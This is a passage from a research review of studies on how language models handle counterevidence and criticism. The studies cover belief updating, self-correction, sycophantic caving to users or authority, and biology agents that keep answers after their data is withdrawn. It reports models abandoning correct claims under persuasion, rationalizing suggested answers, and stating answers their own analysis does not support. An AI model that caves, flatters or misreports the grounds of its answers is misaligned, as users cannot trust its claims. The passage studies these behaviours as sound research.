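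The gap is also a poor indicator of how long a model persists. With default reasoning, when the correct answer had changed by the end, GPT-5.1 finished with its original, now wrong answer in 43.3% of cases. GPT-5-mini did so in 2.0%, despite its gap of 0.668.

After each answer in the default reasoning problems, a second question asked whether the update had strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weaken" for 95.4% of opposing updates, but gave the right main answer after only 20.3% of them. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing without outputting. But evidence can weaken a claim and still leave it probable. In DERELAB, an update counts as weakening only if it changes the correct answer, but this rule is not in the instructions. GPT-5-mini's two answers therefore need not contradict each other, though it was still wrong to keep answering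 yes.

Sadhu and colleagues then asked six of the models the second question first. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in recognizing weakening fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. In the original order, these models had apparently inferred the effect of the update partly from the answer they had just given. A model may therefore work out the explanation of its own answer only after answering. The bias gap stayed about the same or grew when the order changed, and Gemma-4-MoE's rose from −0.007 to 0.259. GPT-5-mini was not among the six models.

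In default reasoning, extended reasoning nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap between accuracy after supporting updates and accuracy after opposing updates. Most of the change came from better answers after opposing updates, but some came from a 9.5-point drop in accuracy after supporting updates. Reasoning before answering does not reliably remove the gap, because GPT-5-mini also reasons first and still has one.

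A model can also keep its answer despite relevant evidence and change it after irrelevant evidence. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in the inheritance problems, but in the easier problems with branching categories, it switched to a wrong answer after 36% of the updates that should have made no difference.

The instructions allowed only one-word answers, so a model that kept saying yes could not offer a rescue. In the classification above, this is silent retention. DERELAB can therefore show that a model kept a claim despite evidence that should have defeated it, but not how the model would have defended the claim.

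### Unnecessary hypotheses with nothing to protect

Models add needless assumptions even when they have no earlier answer to save, so a model that adds one while defending an answer may not be doing so to save that answer. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, described small invented worlds to models, left out some of the rules, and asked for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. In one world, David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, every sorple is a dropant and every dropant is a gomper. All three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy. One response gave this hypothesis and added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows from it.

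Sun and Saparov scored each response in three ways. *Weak accuracy* requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation, while *strong accuracy* requires exactly the simplest set. The *quality* score is the average number of times each of the model's hypotheses appears in the proofs of the observations, divided by the same average for the simplest set. Suppose the simplest set has three hypotheses and the proofs use each three times, for an average of 3. If a model offers five hypotheses, which the proofs use 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, its average is 2 and its quality score is 2/3, or 0.67. A set that leaves any observation unexplained gets a quality score of 0.

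With a single missing rule and one level of categories, all the models in the basic comparison scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. When several rules were missing, adding a second level reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing rules rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, the models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but very rarely found the simplest set. The stronger models, GPT-5.4 and o3, did better, explaining the observations almost every time in the smaller worlds. Their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the worlds grew.

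Sun and Saparov describe four common errors. Models reversed a rule (turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats"), added unnecessary hypotheses, repeated an observation as if it explained itself, or mentioned things that were not in the problem. GPT-4o sorted the faulty responses into these types, and unnecessary hypotheses were the most common at every level of difficulty.

Some unnecessary hypotheses are worse than others. "Every dropant is rainy" is redundant but harmless, since it must be true if every gomper is rainy. Replacing "all rodents are mammals" with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" is worse, because the narrower rules predict nothing about mice. Repeating an observation is worse still, because it predicts nothing new. Popper's reason for preferring the general rule fits best here, since that rule excludes more possibilities and is easier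 to test. Sun and Saparov instead justify their quality score by assuming that a theory with fewer assumptions is more probable, but a rule about all rodents is never more probable than the rules about rats and squirrels that it implies.

These results provide a baseline for judging rescues. An unnecessary assumption in a model's defence of its answer is evidence of rationalization only if the model adds such assumptions more often when it has an answer to defend than when it doesn't.

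### The polyhedron and its monsters

A mathematician can't blame an instrument for a counterexample, but can still keep the conjecture in several ways. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) presents them in a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula. According to the conjecture, every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but not of a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it (16 − 24 + 12 = 4).

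One option is to surrender the conjecture. Lakatos describes four others:

- *Monster-barring* changes the definition to exclude the counterexample. In Campbell, *Grappling with Monsters*, the reply to the hollow cube is "That is not a real polyhedron."
- *Exception-barring* accepts the counterexample and restricts the conjecture. One can exclude exceptions one at a time, starting with solids that have cavities, or retreat to a class that seems safe, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes.
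- *Monster-adjustment* reinterprets the counterexample so that it fits. A certain star-shaped solid gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are twelve interlocking five-pointed stars. If one counts the sixty triangles visible on its surface as the faces, it gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.
- *Lemma-incorporation* finds the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and makes that step a condition of the theorem.

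The proof in the dialogue begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This fails for the hollow cube, because its inner surface is not connected to the outer one. The improved theorem therefore covers only polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed. This condition also excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the formula gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Excluding only solids with cavities would have required a second exception for the frame. Restricting the theorem to convex polyhedra would have excluded both solids, but also many dented ones for which the formula holds.

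In the classification of model responses, monster-barring and exception-barring both count as narrowing or redefining the claim. Exception-barring involves conceding that the original claim was too broad, whereas monster-barring keeps the wording and changes its meaning. Lemma-incorporation also narrows the claim, but the proof gives a reason for the new condition.

Models now produce such counterexamples themselves. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another instance of the same model. Some of the counterexamples exploited an assumption that the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had probably taken for granted. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another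 was a graph with a single vertex, which the model called a "literal counterexample".

Replies of this kind frequently went on to list amendments that would exclude the counterexample, so the model also did the exception-barring. If the conjecture's authors always meant to exclude trivial cases, saying so corrects the wording without weakening the intended claim. The rest of their paper may settle whether they meant this. For instance, an earlier definition that already requires at least two vertices would be independent support, because they wrote it before anyone produced the counterexample.

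### Repairing a definition fifty times

Philosophers test definitions in much the same way. Someone proposes a definition, someone else finds a counterexample, and the first person revises the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this for 20 concepts, including *friend*, *game*, *to lie* and *to forgive*. Drucker wrote a simple definition of each. One instance of a model then produced a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, which gave 6,000 cycles of counterexample and revision. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 produced both the counterexamples and the revisions for 10 rounds, which gave another 1,200 cycles.

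Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5, which also served as judge, rated the definitions for accuracy and conciseness on five-point scales. Accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds, then stopped improving, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The later definitions increasingly resembled lists of special cases, although the models were instructed not to merely list exceptions. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made little difference.

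The counterexamples also got worse. The judge accepted 48% of them at the start of the mixed-model chains and 9% at the end. When Opus 4.5 played both roles, the acceptance rate fell from 69% for the first counterexamples to between 17% and 30% from the sixth round on.

These percentages are probably too high. Five people with philosophical training, including Drucker and Mahowald, rated 60 of the counterexamples from the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of the same set. Individual raters disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of those cases the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. For example, Opus accepted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of *game*, and appealed to how psychologists and game theorists classify it. Four of the five raters said that make-believe without rules is not a game.

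The people often disagreed among themselves, so their ratings are an imperfect standard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters scored between 0.10 and 0.38, and Opus scored 0.42 against the majority verdict. Opus therefore had some ability to tell better counterexamples from worse ones, but it judged them much more leniently than the people did.

Opus accepted 36% of the counterexamples it produced for itself. If people would accept about half as many in every round, only about one in five was valid. This estimate is rough, because the human ratings covered only three of the earlier rounds, but it suggests that most of the repairs addressed problems that did not exist. For example, one definition required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbours lived two miles away. All the raters rejected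 it, because two miles can be close in the countryside. The model should have kept the definition, but its instructions were to revise it. Some of the definitions' added length therefore comes from the experiment requiring the model to give in to invalid counterexamples.

### Is a longer definition a degenerating one?

For Lakatos, a research programme degenerates when its changes only accommodate facts that others have already discovered. Length is not part of his criterion, and a good repair can also lengthen a claim. Even lemma-incorporation lengthens the theorem about polyhedra. A small cube standing on a larger one passes the stretching test, but its vertices minus edges plus faces come to 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2, because the top face of the large cube becomes a ring. The theorem needs a second condition, on the shape of the faces, to exclude this solid.

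The definition "A game is an activity done for fun" illustrates the difference. All the raters and Opus accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. One repair might add "or for money, in the case of poker", while another might redefine a game as an activity with rules and a goal that players accept in order to play. Both are longer than the original, but only the second also covers a professional chess player who hates chess. It makes claims about cases that nobody had raised yet, and some of those claims could be wrong.

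A direct test would be to collect cases on which people largely agree before the first round and keep them away from the models. After each repair, researchers could check how many of these cases the new definition classifies correctly. A repair that handles only the case that prompted it would be ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense, because it predicts nothing new. Drucker and Mahowald did not run such a test. Their closest evidence is that accuracy stopped improving, but Opus rated the accuracy, and the human raters judged only the counterexamples.

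The first few repairs probably did make the definitions harder to fault, as the accuracy ratings also rose during those rounds. This is a less plausible explanation for the shortage of valid counterexamples in the forty-odd rounds that followed, when the definitions kept getting longer without any rise in their ratings. The models may have run out of good objections by then.

Some repairs reversed earlier ones. In the chains for *expert*, Opus added or removed the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just facts, about four times in ten rounds. A degenerating programme keeps a fixed core, but the models sometimes changed what looks like the core of the definition. But for *to forgive*, the idea of giving up resentment stayed in almost every chain.

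The results partly fit degeneration, since the definitions accumulated special cases without getting more accurate. It is unclear whether this happens only with language models. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but they did not ask people to play the same game. A philosopher's definition might also turn into a list of special cases after fifty quick rounds.

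## Experiments that tell a model its own answer is wrong

The models that revised definitions for fifty rounds were told to accept every counterexample. In other experiments, a model commits to an answer, receives criticism, correct feedback or just a request to look again, and decides for itself whether to change the answer. Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside help, and Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the evidence in 2024. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus that models can improve their answers with outside feedback, but several studies cast doubt on whether they can do so alone. Later experiments change one thing at a time, such as who supposedly wrote the wrong answer or whether the model can see it.

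### A second look with nothing new

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to answer a question, then showed them the question again with their answer, which they could keep or change. One set had 709 multiple-choice maths questions. Another had 908 film reviews, from which they had to infer each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. The rating error in the table is the mean squared difference from the true rating, so lower is better.

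| | Maths, first answer | Maths, second look | Rating error, first answer | Rating error, second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 1.59 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| People (average) | 83.0% | 88.0% | 2.43 | 2.00 |

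People began the ratings task with a larger error than any model, so they had more room to improve. The maths comparison is fairer because people started level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gained five points, while Claude lost 1.4. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but the changes made their answers worse about as often as better. For four of the five models, a second look at the maths questions was statistically no better than answering again from scratch. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer GPT-5.2.

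They explain this by arguing that a second look without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. But the people improved without any outside information. Someone who has called 391 prime can discover the mistake by dividing it by 17, which takes more work but no new evidence. The models apparently did not do that kind of work on their second look.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the checks that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, often make after reaching an answer. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have exposed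 a mistake.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off just after that answer and used instructions and examples to steer it toward why the attempt had failed, what would have happened if the model had chosen differently, and how it should change its approach. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers.

The result shows that the models could solve most of these problems, but it exaggerates what better checking would achieve in practice. All 62 answers were wrong, and asking a model why its attempt failed tells it that the answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues did not ask the same questions about correct answers, some of which the models might have abandoned. They also did not report how many of the 62 problems a model would have solved by trying again from the same point. They found that a newer model, MiniMax-M2,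 checked itself more effectively.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* describes a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do. Stronger models avoid the easy mistakes, so the ones they still make tend to be harder to detect.

### The same mistake under another name

A model may leave an error alone because it cannot recognize it, or because it does not check. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the error, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies to it. In the other, Tsui wrote the error into the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. The *blind spot* compares the two:

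blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

The blind spot is 0% if the model does equally well in both versions and 100% if it never recovers from an error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so in most cases the models had the knowledge they needed.

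Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In five datasets commonly used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Tsui then trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models. This reduced its blind spot on school maths problems from 0.97 to 0.35. After the training, it recovered from 55.6% of the user's errors and 36.3% of its own. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots.

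A difference in the errors may explain why this last result seems to conflict with the useless checks of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Tsui mostly planted errors that a capable model would notice, whereas Chen and colleagues studied errors that remained after thousands of words of the model's own reasoning.

The 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections may have come from having another attempt. The two versions also differ in more than the supposed author, because a model corrects the user in a new reply but has to interrupt its own reply to correct itself. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these differences.

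*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) used a third label, tool output. It gave nine models wrong claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, under this label and reports that the models corrected them more often.

### Hiding the first answer

In the main experiment of *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They planted no errors in its answers. They then gave it advice from a second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They had invented the second model, so they could make its advice agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it or be neutral. In half the trials Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

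Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, it differed in 39.2% and 85.0% of trials. With the first answer hidden, Gemma was answering afresh rather than revising an earlier answer. Still, seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it gave Gemma no new information about the city.

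Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- *Another author*: Gemma was told that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared, with 33.2% of answers changing when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.
- *An obvious error*: Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, against 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was not blindly copying.
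- *Invented cities*: the prompt contained all the latitudes, so Gemma did not need to remember any. The effect remained, at 17.2% against 33.2%, which argues against the idea that text in the prompt simply outweighs remembered facts.

The first of these is the best evidence that models favour an answer because it is their own. Other models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, also changed their answers less when they could see those answers, but the follow-up experiments focused mainly on Gemma.

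The same experiment also revealed the opposite fault. Let c be Gemma's confidence in its first answer and q the stated accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. If the adviser's errors are independent of Gemma's, the new odds on the first answer are

c/(1 − c) × (1 − q)/q

These exceed 1 only if c is greater than q, so Gemma should keep its answer whenever it is more confident than the adviser is accurate. With the first answer hidden, it needed far more confidence than that before it kept the answer at least half the time:

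| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence that should be enough | Confidence that Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The top row is the most striking, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information. Gemma was also told that the adviser had learned from the same data, which should have made it give the advice even less weight. Overall, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule when the advice disagreed, but only 1.1 times as far when it agreed.

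The two faults can offset each other, so testing them only together can make Gemma appear to weigh criticism fairly well. When Gemma received opposing advice but could not see its first answer, its final confidence in that answer was 0.30 too low on average. When it could see the answer but received no advice, its confidence was 0.21 too high. When it could see the answer and received opposing advice, its confidence was only 0.09 too high.

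### Ten rounds of good feedback

Jiang and colleagues gave models much better evidence than the word of an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70%, who may well be wrong. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and any available worked solution, explained the mistake to the model without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, with up to ten attempts in all. The experiment covered nine sets of questions and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

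Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below this target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Detailed explanations helped more than just telling the model its answer was wrong. They raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on AIME and 10.6 on GPQA.

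The failures on multiple-choice questions are the hardest to excuse, because a model could answer any four-option question correctly by the fourth attempt just by eliminating each rejected option, without understanding the feedback. Instead, models often returned to the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent repeats by generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed. This helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

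OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that the two Claude versions never solved. Depending on the test and the version, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample. The 100% figures are less reliable because they come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, few of which remained unsolved.

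In one of the published examples of resistance, the model may have been defending a right answer. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution, and chose wheat. The feedback was to look for the crop that had actually started the revolution. Scout answered wheat again, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. Histories of the Green Revolution usually do begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the benchmark's answer key may be wrong. Even so, Scout did not say that the feedback might be mistaken. It silently retained its answer, restating its case as if nobody had objected.

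Feedback still works much of the time. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models tried to repair flawed responses with or without feedback about the flaw. On 2,000 responses with deliberately introduced flaws, feedback raised a large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. On a more natural set of 1,000 cases, the large model improved from 70% to 89% and the small one from 26% to 53%. Stubbornness therefore limits how much models learn from criticism, most clearly on the hard questions they still get wrong after several attempts.

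### Giving up what was right

Jiang and colleagues criticized only answers that were wrong according to the answer key, whereas experiments on caving start from correct answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five true claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model trained on text cannot really know anything, but offered no evidence against the claims themselves.

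All eight models available in October 2025 eventually gave way, typically after three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026 were harder to persuade. Some, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the appeals to friendship and pointed out the manipulation, but the philosophical arguments eventually worked on them. A model would first concede that its confidence only reflected statistics in its training data, then accept that this applied to the claim at issue, and finally withdraw it.

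That last step does not follow, because a model's confidence would come from its training data whether the Earth were round or flat. By Bayes' rule, the observation therefore favours neither. The model could have admitted that it had no answer to the argument and still kept its claim, as Newtonians did with unexplained anomalies. Sokol and colleagues report that none of the models did this when they gave way.

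Their criterion may make the models look weaker than they are. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. They treated a refusal to judge whether the Earth is flat the same as a claim that it is. Some models may also have been playing along, despite instructions meant to discourage this. When a user asked DeepSeek's model to be vulnerable, it replied, "There is nothing left to hide behind", and then agreed that the Earth is flat. They also did not test people in the same conversations.

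In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning protects against *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. They asked a model a neutrally worded question, then asked it again with a wrong answer attributed to either the user or a Stanford professor. The model did not see its first answer, so the experiment tests how susceptible it is to suggestion when it has no earlier answer to defend. The table shows how often models switched to the professor's answer on questions they had originally answered correctly.

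| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, in some cases a great deal, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to cave.

When a model did adopt the suggestion after reasoning, the reasoning often concealed why. On questions with a right answer, the most common pattern was a sudden switch, in which the argument supported another answer, or none, but the conclusion gave the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggestion. On questions of opinion, the model mostly listed the advantages of the suggested view and left out the drawbacks.

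Feng and colleagues call this rationalization, and the sudden switches fit that description well. The calculation errors are weaker evidence, since models also miscalculate when nobody has suggested an answer. We would need to know whether these errors favour the suggested answer more often than chance would predict. Feng and colleagues also used the internal activity of three open models to estimate which answer each model favoured at successive points in its reasoning. The preference for the suggested answer grew as the reasoning went on, so the models had not simply settled on it at the start and then written a justification.

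The trade-off between stubbornness and caving also appears without social pressure. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) gave about thirty models small logic problems. In one, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one, so the conclusion is that she will study late. Adding the premise that she will study late if the library stays open makes that conclusion uncertain. Adding instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read does not change it. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions that had become uncertain were typically worse at keeping conclusions that still held.

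### Commitment, confidence and training

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's oversensitivity to criticism could come from training on human ratings, which may reward deference, but they did not compare models with and without such training. Their results fit this explanation only partly, because a model trained to please should also overrate agreement, and Gemma barely did. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the professor's suggestion swayed models more than the user's in 21 of 24 comparisons, although a flatterer would want to please the user. Some of what researchers count as sycophancy is probably deference to a source that the model has reason to trust.

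*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* followed its chemistry model through three stages of training. At the first stage, the model abandoned correct answers about five times as often when told it was wrong as when neutrally asked to review its answer. By the third stage, after training on people's or programs' preferences among several answers, the ratio was about nine. The ratio rose because the model abandoned fewer correct answers under neutral review. When told it was wrong, it abandoned nearly the same share at both stages, 31.0% at the first and 32.3% at the third.

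Two studies disagree on whether a model resists feedback more when it is confident, perhaps because they measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability that Gemma gave to the chosen option, and found that Gemma changed its answer less often the more confident it was. Jiang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the words and digits in a written-out multiplication, and found no link between confidence and resistance to feedback. Much of that text is routine, so the average may reveal little about how sure the model is of the result.

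### The unrecorded excuses

Most of these experiments record only whether the answer changed. Gemma had to reply with a fixed phrase and a letter. Tsui used another model to judge whether the final answer was right, and Jiang and colleagues classified a failure as resistance whether the model disputed the feedback or ignored it. Feng and colleagues classified reasons, but only reasons for adopting someone else's answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* notes that studies of self-correction have largely neglected models' explanations of their own errors. These experiments therefore don't measure how often a model that keeps a wrong answer explains away the evidence against it, or how good its explanations are.

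In two DeepSeek-R1 traces published by Chen and colleagues, the model explained its decisions, but only the first explanation can be checked. In a geometry problem, the model noticed that part of a triangle was supposed to have an area of 288, while the coordinates in the accompanying drawing code gave the whole triangle an area of 81. It concluded that the drawing was not to scale and started again without the coordinates. Anyone can check against the problem whether the model was wrong to assume that the drawing was to scale. In a problem about Sudoku-like grids, the model adopted a formula "according to references I found" and later settled on 47, which was wrong, citing the time it had spent and "the references I recall". It didn't name any of these references, so readers can't check them.

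## Experiments that withdraw or reverse the data

Researchers can check and alter evidence they supply themselves, unlike the references that DeepSeek-R1 said it recalled, which nobody can check. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents biological datasets with a question about each. They removed or reversed the evidence for the right answer and had the same agents answer again in fresh runs. If an agent had worked out its answer from the data, the edits should have affected that answer.

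### Three edited versions of each dataset

The main questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark with 193 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. These studies measure how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Zhang and Li needed questions that a single statistic, calculated from the data, could decide. They found 22, then dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer. They pre-registered the statistic for each of the remaining 18, meaning that they fixed it before running the agents, and made three edited versions of the data:

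- *Null*: they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed cells and donors, which leaves the evidence intact.
- *Withdrawal*: they deleted the relevant gene or group of cells, or made the candidate cell types equally common, so that the data no longer settle the question.
- *Reversal*: they swapped the values of two genes, moved a gene's activity to another cell type or thinned out a cell population, so that the data support a different option.

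They recalculated the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had the intended effect. They also ran all the files, including the originals, through the same program, because an agent in an early trial had discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.

Three of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and two on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. A sixth, the biomedical agent Biomni, also used Sonnet 5. The agents could run code but had no web access. Each answered every version three times, except Biomni, which answered each version once.

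Let E, W and R be the original, withdrawn and reversed data, and let a(E) be the agent's answer on E, and so on. Let k be the benchmark's correct option and k′ the option that the reversed data support. Finally, flag(W) means that the agent says the withdrawn data do not support an answer. *Evidence-grounded accuracy* is

EGA = P[a(E) = k ∧ (a(W) ≠ a(E) ∨ flag(W)) ∧ a(R) = k′]

An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or flags the problem after the data is withdrawn, and switches to the newly supported option after the data is reversed.

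### The missing PECAM1 gene

One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value in the original data. To withdraw the evidence, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data. To reverse it, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which made PAX7 look like the endothelial marker.

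| Agent | Runs | Original | Withdrawn | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Biomni | 10 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All sixteen runs were correct on the original data, but only Haiku's three runs meet the conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy on this question is 3/16 (19%). The other options are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can choose PECAM1 by elimination without measuring it.

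After the deletion, Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was not in the dataset but chose it anyway as "the only option left". This response doesn't count as a flag, because Opus also wrote that the data partly supported its answer. But anyone who read the explanation would have learned that the gene was missing, so the score understates how candid this run was.

### Accurate with or without the data

The table gives the results for all 18 questions as percentages. "Credit after withdrawal" is the agent's score against the original answer key once the evidence for that answer is gone.

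| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | – | 72 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude agents scored an average of 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and some background, but their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. Random variation explains little of this drop, since the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after a null edit, as often as when they repeated a run on unchanged data.

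In 35% of runs after a withdrawal, the Claude agents said that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the old answer. The multiple-choice format is partly responsible, because an agent that has to choose may as well give its best guess. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on the original data. Credit for the old answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

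Reversing the data is a better test than withdrawing it, because reversed data still support one of the options. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. In the rest they moved to a third option or gave no answer.

To test whether the agents were unable to analyse the data, Zhang and Li took ten questions that mention genes and replaced every gene name in the files and the text with a meaningless identifier. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed (94% to 91%). The agents now followed 93% of reversals instead of 58%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but what they remembered about the genes had probably kept them from acting on the analysis.

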